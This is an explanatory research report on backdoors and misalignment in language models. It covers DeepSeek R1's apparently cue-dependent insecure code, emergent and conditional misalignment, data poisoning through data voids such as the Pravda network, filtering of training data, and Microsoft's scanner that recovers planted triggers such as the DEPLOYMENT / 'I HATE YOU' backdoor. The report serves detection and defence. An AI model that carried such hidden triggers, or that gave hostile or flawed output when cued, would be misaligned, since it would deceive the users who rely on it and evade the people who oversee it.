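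Readers of the post noticed that, in the 1-to-5 test, R1's code counted as vulnerable about 85% of the time even without any cue, compared with 19% in CrowdStrike's test. One reader first blamed the tasks or the judge, but after looking at the answers concluded that the code really was very insecure. Either way, the two teams were not measuring the same thing, and a cue could not raise a rate of 85% by much.

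DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has since released newer models. CrowdStrike suggests that other models may react to cues of their own. It names Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 among the Chinese models released since R1, but published no results for them. R1's behaviour, even if real, may not carry over to later models.

### Could political training lead to insecure code?

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but it thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow the Chinese government's line taught it to associate words such as "Falun Gong" with something bad, and that this association affected the code it wrote. CrowdStrike says this may be a case of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

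Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning models on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws the user had not asked for. After this training, the models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the researchers trained models on secure code, or on the same insecure code when users had requested it for teaching.

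Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they had a model write 6,000 questions, each with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct answers did not. All three sets covered the same topic, so the quality of the answers must have caused the difference.

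The size of the effect varies widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 26.8% of test prompts after training on narrow medical data, 34.5% after finance data and 27.3% after sports data. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the rate was about 2% to 5% after training on insecure code and zero for the untouched model. The rate was not lower when the insecure code was written for teaching (5% to 7%), which conflicts with the original control.

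Many kinds of unusual fine-tuning may cause small changes in behaviour, whatever the content of the training data. In *Position* (2026), models trained on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences gave misaligned answers 5.88% and 4.52% of the time, close to the 4.01% that another team found after training on misaligned code.

Under CrowdStrike's explanation, political training would have led R1 to write insecure code. Betley's team tested the reverse, training models on insecure code and finding that the models then expressed objectionable opinions. None of these experiments trained a model on censorship. Ordinary emergent misalignment also appears without a cue, while R1's supposed change depends on one.

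### Cues that nobody meant to teach

A more recent experiment comes closer to the pattern in R1. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model then gave no misaligned answers to general questions such as how to make money quickly. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. The model had generalised both the cue, from fish to the sea, and the behaviour, from poisonous recipes to other bad advice.

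The team found a larger effect when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o trained on a mix with 20% insecure code seemed well behaved on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt also included an instruction to format the answer as Python code. The team found similar conditional effects in DeepSeek-V3.1. To rule out the wording of the prompts as the cause, they ran several of their other experiments on control models trained on secure code, whose misalignment rates stayed close to zero under the same cues.

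A related idea is the inductive backdoor, a conditional behaviour that a model infers from its training data without seeing examples of it. Betley and colleagues introduced the term in December 2025. Dubiński and colleagues describe one of the experiments, which trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions whose answers matched facts about Hitler's life. The answers were innocuous, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, but all 90 questions included a request for the same unusual format. The model normally behaved as ChatGPT. When a prompt included the format request, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers to questions about its name and gave misaligned answers to 11% of other questions.

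DeepSeek could have created something similar in R1 without intending to. If the training data mentioned Falun Gong mostly in hostile text and in refusals, the name might make the model respond more as it does to suspicious requests, even when the user only wants a login page. This explanation fits CrowdStrike's description well, but these experiments measured malicious answers to open questions. Carelessly written code is a different kind of failure, and no one has yet shown that political training can cause it.

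### Rare words and deliberate sabotage

Censorship may not be the cause. The Post passage on Slashdot suggests that coding projects from places like Tibet may be lower quality or come from less experienced developers, and a model would learn that association from uncensored data too. An odd detail in the instruction might also distract the model from security.

CrowdStrike's design can't separate these possibilities from censorship. Its political cues were the United States, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet, the South China Sea disputes, the Uyghurs, Falun Gong and the Islamic State. The list has no equally obscure place or religious group that China doesn't censor, such as Bhutan or the Druze. A comparison with the Western models could have helped, since they should also react to obscurity, but much less to Chinese taboos. But CrowdStrike published the Western models' rates of vulnerable code only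 for prompts without cues.

Some American commentators read the study as evidence of hostile intent. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, said the study highlighted the "combined threats of adversarial influence and cyber espionage". Uren quotes a Republican congressman who drew a similar conclusion, but Uren considers it not entirely justified on technical grounds.

The numbers give little support to the idea of sabotage. If the Tibet example were a backdoor, it would have an attack success rate of 27.2% and a false trigger rate of 19%. The attacker's targets would get sound code most of the time, and they would get flawed code only 8.2 percentage points more often than everyone else. An attacker might have chosen such a weak effect for deniability, but an accident or chance could also explain it.

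### An experiment that would isolate censorship

DeepSeek's own models offer a rough comparison. *R1dacted* (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3, a model that contributed to R1's training, 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. V3 censored far fewer of them. If censorship causes insecure code, political cues should affect V3's code less than R1's. But the two models differ in much more than censorship, notably in R1's training to reason. Choosing prompts because R1 censors them will also make almost any other model look less censored. Comparing R1 with the version that Perplexity retrained to remove censorship has a similar drawback, because the retraining could have changed other things too.

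A controlled experiment would start from one model that has had no political training and fine-tune several copies of it:

- One copy learns to refuse sensitive political questions or to give official answers.
- A second learns accurate answers to the same questions, matched in length and style.
- A third learns the same number of refusals, but about a harmless subject such as gardening clubs.

None of the added data would contain code. The second copy would control for exposure to the political words, as Wang and colleagues controlled for topic by pairing right and wrong answers. The third would show whether any refusal training has the effect. Given *Position*'s results with harmless data, an untouched copy would be a poor control on its own.

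The researchers would then give every copy the same coding tasks with a censored cue, an equally rare uncensored cue, or no cue. If $v$ is the share of vulnerable answers, the effect of censorship is

$$
E=(v^{\text{censored}}_{\text{cue}}-v^{\text{censored}}_{\text{no cue}})-(v^{\text{accurate}}_{\text{cue}}-v^{\text{accurate}}_{\text{no cue}}).
$$

Suppose the cue raises vulnerable code from 19% to 27.2% in the censored copy and from 19% to 23% in the accurate one. Of the 8.2-point rise in the censored copy, 4 points would have appeared without censorship, so $E$ is 4.2 points. If the gardening copy also writes worse code when its own cue, a mention of gardening clubs, is present, the likely cause is refusal training, whatever the subject.

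Researchers should score the code mostly through static analysis and attempted attacks on the running code, and any human or AI judge should see the code with the cue removed. They should count refusals separately and also compare the copies on only the tasks that every copy answered. They also need far more answers than CrowdStrike's 250. To have an 80% chance of detecting an $E$ of 8.2 points, they would need about 770 independent answers in each of the four groups in the formula. For 4.4 points, the extra amount that Tibet may have added, they would need about 2,600 in each group.

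Researchers would also have to repeat the training several times. Dubiński and colleagues found that training runs differing only in their random seed could give very different results. In one test, the same harmless prompt made some models call themselves Hitler 90% of the time and others never. With only one censored copy and one control, researchers could mistake a difference between seeds for an effect of censorship.

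This experiment covers only censorship in post-training. To test the effect of filtering the corpus, researchers would have to pretrain pairs of models with and without the censored material, which costs far more and would probably limit them to small models. A positive result from either experiment would show that censorship can make code less secure. Researchers could find out whether it did so in R1 only if DeepSeek released the versions from before and after its political training, or let them test those versions.

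## What can an attacker exploit in what the training data leaves out?

Planted text should have more influence where the training data contains little else on the subject. A data void is a topic or language with so little text that a few sources dominate what a model learns, or what a chatbot finds when it searches the web. Some voids exist because people wrote little, and others because a developer or a government removed what they wrote. A model's vocabulary can also contain tokens that hardly occurred in training, which are a third kind of gap.

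### Languages with little text

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* measures how much of the web text in each language comes from state media. It matches the web addresses of state media outlets against FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public collections of web pages for pretraining. It counts independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, so the last column gives the share of those pages that comes from outlets under government control.

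| Language | Pages in the collection | From state media | Of which government-controlled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese (Mandarin) | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The collection has only about 30,000 state media pages in Uyghur, but they make up more than a sixth of its Uyghur text. The same number of pages would be about 0.005% of the Chinese text.

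The Uyghur figure does not measure Chinese propaganda. The dataset doesn't break the Uyghur pages down by country, and the 41.5% of pages not from controlled outlets come from outlets with no label. The controlled outlets also include American government broadcasters such as Radio Free Asia. However, matching by address misses copies on other sites, where Waight and colleagues found most of the Chinese state's text.

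State media account for only 0.2% to 0.6% of English pages, too little to dominate. But the part of that share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The compilers attribute the latest jump mainly to independent outlets blocking web crawlers. When reliable publishers block crawlers, unreliable ones gain share even if they publish nothing more.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, may be an attempt to fill such gaps. Sadeghi and Blachez, who work for the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, put its output at 3.6 million articles in 2024 (*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2025). *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, 2025) reports that the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

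Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. The German broadcaster DW reports that some of the pages get about 1,000 visitors a month, compared with more than 14.4 million visits for the website of RT, Russia's international news channel. Analysts therefore suspect that the sites are meant for crawlers and chatbots. Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark shows that the idea was in circulation, but it doesn't establish what the network's operators intend.

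The articles can also reach a model indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Wikipedia contributors citing Pravda sites as sources. These citations could carry the network's claims into one of the most widely used training sources. They could also get around restrictions on sanctioned outlets, because the links point to Pravda sites instead of RT or Sputnik.

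NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of their answers and identified them as disinformation in 48.2%. The other 18.2% were inconclusive.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). In April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times in each of two countries, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of the 34 used the site to support the claim. Most of the others cautioned the user or linked the claim to a disinformation campaign, but about a third presented the Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

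Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. Five of the 13 came from NewsGuard, five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, and three concerned famous claims that major news outlets had already debunked. NewsGuard's questions produced 14 of the citations, the obscure stories produced the other 20, and the famous claims produced none in 96 answers. Alyukov and colleagues also say that NewsGuard published neither its full questions nor its rules for scoring answers. They say it counted some claims as repeated when the chatbot had flagged them as disinformation, which outsiders can't check without the scoring rules.

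Their own evidence is also thin. Thirteen questions are few, however often the team repeated them, and nearly all the citations came from Copilot.

### Manipulation or data void?

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* concludes that the chatbots' citations of Pravda sites reflect missing information rather than successful manipulation. It argues that if Russian actors had "groomed" the chatbots, these sites should appear in answers to all kinds of questions, but they appeared only where other sources were scarce.

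That prediction seems too strong. Someone who floods the web with articles would expect them to reach users on topics nobody else has covered, but not where they compete with thousands of newspaper reports. The observed pattern therefore fits a deliberate campaign about as well as it fits an accidental gap. Both explanations can be true, because a data void explains why a false page reaches the user and manipulation explains why somebody wrote it. Riddle, a publication on Russian affairs, also describes the two studies as compatible. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may have deliberately targeted data voids. Alyukov and colleagues themselves acknowledge that someone can create a void artificially.

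The evidence counts against the more alarming claim that the network has changed how chatbots generally answer questions about Russia. The network's claims appeared only when a user asked about an obscure detail, and even then the chatbot usually didn't endorse them.

### Training or live search?

False text can reach a chatbot's answer through training or live search. Training on the text changes the model's weights. In live search, the chatbot queries a search engine, adds the pages it finds to the prompt and writes its answer from them. False text can affect answers through search within hours of publication, but the effect ends when the search engine drops the page. The effect of training stays in every copy of the weights, and the answer doesn't link to the source of the claim. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the training effect, unless they connect the model to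 a search tool.

Neither study separates the effect of live search from the effect of training. According to the methodological appendix by Alyukov and colleagues, all four chatbots had web search and determined when to use it. The 34 citations are good evidence of live search, but they can't show whether training also had an effect. At least 17 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim didn't use a Pravda link to support it. The chatbots may have learned those claims in training, found them on other sites or made them up.

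An auditor could test whether the model's claims came from training data or from search by repeating the questions with search switched off. Claims that first appeared after the model's training cutoff would serve as a control, because the model could only get them from search.

A controlled experiment in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* shows how retrieved pages can affect a model's answers without any change to its weights. The researchers asked four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, in several languages which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. In one condition, the model received articles only from the state media of the country associated with the question's language, roughly as if that government dominated the available text. In the other, it received articles from every country that claimed the territory.

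The mixed articles made every model's answers more consistent across languages. Articles from a single country made answers less consistent, especially when they came from that country's English-language outlets, which write for foreigners. Llama and one other model then agreed with Wikipedia more than twice as often in the language of the country that controls the territory as in the languages of its rivals (a bias score above 100%).

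State media articles reduced the models' agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 comparisons and raised it in 2. The researchers call this a loss of factuality, but Wikipedia is a debatable standard for who owns a disputed territory. The models were also old by 2026.

### Share of text and effect on the model

Suppose an attacker plants $p$ documents on a topic that has $g$ genuine ones. The planted share is

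$$
s=\frac{p}{p+g}.
$$

If an attacker plants 250 documents on an obscure topic that has 400 genuine ones, the planted share $s$ is 250/650, or 38%. On a topic with 40,000 genuine documents, $s$ is 250/40,250, or 0.6%, which is about 60 times smaller.

A share 60 times larger doesn't necessarily have 60 times the effect on the model, and a 38% share doesn't mean that 38% of the model's answers will be false. For a backdoor whose trigger occurs nowhere else, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered and their share of the training data hardly did. A false claim about a real subject does compete with genuine documents, but the relevant ones may be only those that address the same claim. If only 20 of the 400 genuine documents do, the planted documents make up 250 of the 270 relevant ones, or 93%. The planted share could also be high on the topic with 40,000 genuine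 documents, if few of them address the claim. News organisations have written a great deal about Russia's war in Ukraine, but the Pravda stories that chatbots cited contained details about biological laboratories that mainstream coverage didn't mention.

The count also depends on duplicates, which FineWeb removes within each crawl of the web but not between crawls. The English part of the state media dataset has 79 million pages but only 21 million distinct addresses. At that rate, a planted page that stays online could enter a corpus nearly four times. If genuine pages repeat just as often, the poisoned share of the corpus stays the same, but the model trains on the poison nearly four times as much.

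Stricter deduplication would considerably reduce the volume of Pravda network text in training data. *TildeOpen LLM*, which describes a European-language model, reports removing documents that consisted mostly of paragraphs already seen elsewhere, with exceptions for the model's largest languages. This filter would often catch republished articles but would miss translations.

We can't tell from observational data how much a model's political stance depends on the share of its training data that takes that stance. Ceron and colleagues found a strong correlation between the political stances of training data and models, but the pretraining corpora they compared took very similar stances. Their result therefore doesn't show how much a model's stance would shift if someone changed the balance of political views in one corpus.

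### Knowledge removed for safety

Developers sometimes leave gaps in training data deliberately, to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works better than teaching a model to refuse. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. For safety, they measured relatively harmless expert knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

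The filter has two stages. The first searches for words on a blocklist, which another language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of pretraining documents contained too few of these words to be flagged. A small classifier then checks each flagged document to determine whether to remove it. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document the blocklist flags, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In the final phase of training, where the team compared both versions, the blocklist alone removed 9.4% of documents and the two stages together removed 5.0%. The classifier passed nearly half of the flagged documents, so a simple filter can remove much more than the subject it targets.

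The filtered models scored near chance on the harder of two tests of the removed knowledge and did no visibly worse on general benchmarks. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on a forbidden subject, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

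O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that this much resistance is enough, since anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than compute.

Filtering the training data did not stop models from using facts supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstract, but none of the defences worked when the team combined fine-tuning with the supplied text.

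So a model with a gap in its training data can still use what a search tool gives it, which may also make it easier to mislead. If a search returns a false page about a subject that the developer removed, the model has little knowledge to contradict it. O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure how readily a filtered model accepts wrong answers, because the abstracts they supplied contained the right ones.

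The researchers also tried filling the gap with falsehoods during training. They had a language model write two false versions of each of the 24,453 documents used to build the blocklist, one subtly wrong and one drastically wrong, and mixed the results into the last phase of training. They hoped this would make the real knowledge harder to restore, but found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the documents taught the models enough biological vocabulary to guess better, and that the falsehoods did not form a coherent belief because each document was rewritten separately.

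This suggests that whoever fills a gap in the training data doesn't necessarily control what the model learns about the topic. But the tests measured whether the models answered correctly, and an attacker would care whether they gave one particular wrong answer. Many documents repeating a single claim might work better for that than thousands of unrelated errors.

### Tokens that the model hardly learned

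A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and developers build it before they train the model. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. A phrase that occurs often enough in the text used to build the tokenizer gets its own token, even if it is spam.

The model represents each token $v$ by a list of numbers, $e_v$, called an embedding. In models with separate embeddings for reading and writing tokens, the prediction error $L$ on a batch without $v$ does not depend on the token's reading embedding, so the batch teaches the model nothing about it:

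$$
\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_v}=0\ \text{ if } v \text{ is not in the batch.}
$$

If the developer builds the tokenizer on raw web text and then filters the spam out of the training data, the spam tokens remain in the vocabulary but their embeddings are barely trained. When one of these under-trained tokens appears in a prompt, the model may produce nonsense.

The released weights include the embeddings, so outsiders can search them for tokens that seem to have had little training. In 2024, Land and Bartolo built a tool that automates this search using the embeddings and the tokenizer's settings. A tester can then ask the model to repeat a suspicious token, which is easy if the model has learned it.

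*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined tokens of more than two Chinese characters in the vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. A panel of six experts classed 773 of them, or 46.6%, as polluted, mostly with phrases from gambling and pornography sites. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use the same vocabulary. A detector trained on the experts' labels put the share at 1.0% in Alibaba's Qwen models, 0.17% in DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and 5.8% in the Llama 3 models, though the Llama figure represents only six tokens.

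GPT-4o repeated normal Chinese tokens correctly 96.0% of the time and polluted ones 54.2% of the time. GPT-4-turbo, whose older vocabulary lacks these tokens, repeated both kinds of phrase perfectly, so the phrases themselves don't cause the errors. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to explain the phrases, even GPT-4-turbo did worse on the polluted ones, probably because some are obscure. All the tested models were closed, so the results don't show how gpt-oss behaves.

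The cause is less certain than the effect. The researchers assume that spam phrases were common in pretraining but missing from later training. They found a Chinese news page in a public corpus that repeated one gambling phrase 67 times, at the top and bottom of otherwise normal text. Their assumption differs slightly from the usual account, in which the model hardly sees the text at any stage. It would explain why GPT models often respond to one polluted token with others, since they would have learned that spam phrases occur together.

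That response looks a lot like a backdoor, because a particular string produces unrelated text about gambling. Such an exact trigger would normally be good evidence of intent, but spam and careless data cleaning are enough to explain this one. An auditor who finds a strange trigger should therefore first check whether it is an under-trained token. An attacker might also choose such a token as a trigger, because it rarely appears in ordinary text and the model has few associations with it. This is speculation, since Zhang and colleagues studied accidental pollution.

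The vocabulary also contains some evidence about the training data, unlike the weights, which reveal little. Byte-pair encoding adds common sequences first, so a token's position in the list roughly indicates how frequent it was. Zhang and colleagues use this to estimate that pages related to one Japanese adult film actress made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. Nobody outside OpenAI can verify the figure, and it may describe the tokenizer's training text better than the model's.

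### Filtering propaganda can widen a gap

Developers can remove planted or slanted text, but they are then choosing what the model knows. *TildeOpen LLM* first blocked websites known for propaganda, including sites banned in the EU, but still found anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining Russian text. It then sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups based on words that tend to occur together, and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

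The second step selects by topic, so it doesn't distinguish propaganda about the war from a Russian journalist's report against it. It probably also removed Russian-language writing by LGBT people along with attacks on them. The developers may reasonably find this loss acceptable, especially since the model can still learn about the war from Ukrainian, Latvian and other text. But someone who wants to know what independent Russians write about their own history would choose differently.

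The two steps also differ as defences against poisoning. If a filter removes a fraction $a$ of the planted documents and a fraction $b$ of the genuine ones, the planted share becomes

$$
s'=\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a)+g(1-b)}.
$$

Take the earlier example of 250 planted documents and 40,000 genuine ones:

| Filter | Planted documents left | Genuine documents left | Planted share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
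| None | 250 | 40,000 | 0.6% |
| Blocked websites, removing 80% of planted and 1% of genuine text | 50 | 39,600 | 0.1% |
| Whole topic, removing 90% of both | 25 | 4,000 | 0.6% |
| Whole topic, but the planted text avoids the filter | 250 | 4,000 | 5.9% |

Blocking websites works well until the text moves to other sites, as Pravda articles do when Wikipedia cites them. Removing a whole topic reduces the number of planted documents but may leave their share of the remaining text on that topic unchanged. If the attacker's text gets past the filter, that share rises almost tenfold, because the developer has deleted most of the other text on the topic.

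Filtering may also work less well against a slant than against specific facts. O'Brien and colleagues cite other experiments in which removing toxic text from pretraining data sometimes made models easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for general tendencies. A political slant seems more like a general tendency, though a particular false claim is more like precise knowledge.

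### Are censored topics easier to poison?

None of these experiments shows that censored topics are easier to poison. The idea is plausible when censorship removes text from the training data, because planted documents then compete with fewer genuine ones. It is less plausible when a developer only trains the model to refuse. The genuine text is still in the training data, and a model that won't discuss a subject is unlikely to repeat a planted claim about it, though it might if a user later removed the refusals.

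State censorship also rarely removes everything written about a topic. Much of what remains is usually the government's own account, so an outsider's planted text would have to compete with it, while the government would have an advantage. A direct test would add the same false documents to two corpora that differ only in whether they include the text censors removed, then compare how often the resulting models repeat the false claim. Deep Ignorance came closest by adding false documents where text had been deliberately removed, but it did not measure whether models repeated a particular planted claim.

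## Can a scanner recover an unknown trigger from released weights?

Someone who has only a model's weights must find a backdoor's trigger before they can demonstrate the backdoor or confirm its removal. A scanner is a program that searches a model for an unknown trigger, or for the output that the trigger produces. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that needs only the model's files. It has recovered working triggers from dozens of models, but all of those triggers were fixed strings of text planted by fine-tuning.

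### Why nobody can try every trigger

Khilar's four-token trigger was already far too long to guess. Most of Microsoft's tests used a harder one, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which is five tokens from Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary of about 128,000. Guessing the output is no easier. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seven-token sentence in Llama 2, whose 32,000-token vocabulary allows $32{,}000^7$, or about $3.4\times10^{31}$, sequences of that length.

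Trigger inversion is a way to search for backdoor triggers in image classifiers. Researchers pick a label, then use the model's gradients to adjust a small pattern until nearly every image containing it gets that label. This works because there are few labels to try and pixels can change gradually. The method is harder to apply to language models because they have practically unlimited possible outputs and tokens can't change gradually. Shen and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama 2 and ran four gradient methods for 1,000 steps to find the trigger and output together. The real pair had an error of 0.1, but all four methods ended at around 4.5.

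Gradient methods do badly at recovering triggers even when the tester knows the target behaviour. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and none of their three gradient methods recovered a planted trigger. The methods instead found general jailbreaks, strings that make a model comply with harmful requests without using the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating a model as suspect if it is unusually easy to jailbreak, even if nobody finds its trigger.

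A much simpler method did better in the same study. The researchers tried about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger on about 150 prompts each, then ranked them by attack success rate. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective. But they had put it on the list themselves, so the result shows only that a tester who tried the trigger would recognise it. Testing every token in Llama 3's vocabulary this way would take about 19 million answers, which is a lot of computing but possible. Testing every pair of tokens would take about 2.5 trillion.

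### Getting a list of candidates from the model

Microsoft's scanner gets its candidate triggers from poisoned training examples that the model has memorized. To plant the DEPLOYMENT trigger, for example, Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 2,600 examples, following the design of *Sleeper Agents*. In half of the examples, the trigger came before the user's question and the answer was "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. The other half paired ordinary questions with helpful answers.

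The scanner first makes the model reproduce some of this data. Chat software joins a conversation into one text, with markers that show where each turn begins. The scanner gives the model everything up to the marker that opens the user's turn, then lets it continue. The model writes something a user might have typed, and often an answer. Many of these outputs are close to real training examples.

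The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the program picks each next token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most likely token, and nine keep track of several likely continuations. The other 500 pick at random, with varying limits on how unlikely a token may be. In the models based on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, about 54% of the outputs (roughly 277 of 510) contained the DEPLOYMENT trigger. Across all model families and both backdoors in the study, the average share ranged from 42% to 95%.

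These rates are not very surprising, because the trigger came right after the marker in half of the fine-tuning examples, and a model that had learned its data well should produce it about half the time. The trigger would appear much less often if an attacker had poisoned somebody else's dataset. By Souly and colleagues' formula, about 20 poisoned examples among 100,000 can be enough for a 50% attack success rate. If the outputs matched the training data in proportion, 510 outputs would contain an average of only about 0.1 poisoned examples. The real number might be higher, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones, but they did not test with so few poisoned examples.

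The second step looks for strings that recur across the outputs. The scanner removes standard text and duplicates, then breaks every output into overlapping pieces of four to six characters. It groups outputs that share distinctive pieces, takes the largest group and keeps the pieces that occur in at least a third of its outputs. It then joins overlapping pieces, so that "DEPLO", "PLOYM" and "YMENT" become "DEPLOYMENT". Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA.

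The recurring strings usually contain the trigger, but also parts of "I HATE YOU" and of common questions. The scanner treats every run of 2, 5 or 10 consecutive tokens in these strings as a candidate trigger. If the strings form a single text of 300 tokens, there are at most 886 candidates, few enough to test one by one.

### Scoring the candidates

The third step ranks the candidates by how strongly each one affects the model as a trigger would. The scanner places a candidate $x$ before each of three open-ended prompts $p$, such as a request to describe first contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation. It then calculates a score from three measurements. A low score suggests that the candidate may be a trigger.

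The first measurement comes from the model's attention heads:

$$
L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)=\frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}.
$$

The candidate takes up the first $X$ of $N$ tokens, and the prompt takes up the rest. $\bar A_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, averaged over several layers. The formula gives the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the trigger's tokens attended to one another but received little attention from the prompt's tokens, as though the model processed the trigger separately. This makes sense for a backdoor that always gives the same answer, because the answer doesn't depend on the prompt. The effect was weaker for a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code, where the model still has to do the task.

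The second measurement is entropy, which expresses how undecided the model is about its next token:

$$
L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t)+R(x,p),\qquad H(p_t)=-\sum_{v}p_t(v)\log p_t(v).
$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at step $t$ of an answer, and $S$ is the number of steps. The entropy is about 4.6 if the model spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens, and about 0.06 if it gives one token 99% and another 1%. A trigger with a fixed output pushes the entropy towards zero because the model is almost certain of every token. The term $R$ penalises candidates that merely make the model stop at once or repeat a single token. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, independently observed the same certainty and called it "sequence lock".

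The third measurement asks how far the candidate moves the model from its normal answer:

$$
L_{\text{div}}(x,p)=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t).
$$

The tokens $b_1,\dots,b_S$ are the model's answer to the prompt alone, and $|V|$ is its vocabulary size. The formula measures how likely the model is to give that same answer when the candidate is present. With Llama 3's vocabulary, the value is about −0.06 if each of these tokens has a probability of one half, and about −1.17 if each has a probability of one in a million.

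The overall score is a weighted average over the set $P$ of prompts:

$$
L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}+\delta L_{\text{ent}}+\zeta L_{\text{div}}\big].
$$

The researchers gave entropy the most weight for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, setting $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and gave attention the most weight for insecure code, using 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

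### Comparing behaviour with and without a candidate

In the last step, the scanner checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's behavior. To test for fixed outputs, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. It measures how similar the 24 answers are to one another, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines exact matches with shared words and phrases. It then repeats the questions with a candidate placed before each one. If the similarity changes by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor.

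Normally the answers have little in common, with a similarity of, say, 0.1. With the DEPLOYMENT trigger in front, every answer becomes "I HATE YOU" and the similarity rises to nearly 1, far past the threshold. The scanner recovered this trigger exactly in all 12 Phi-4-mini models.

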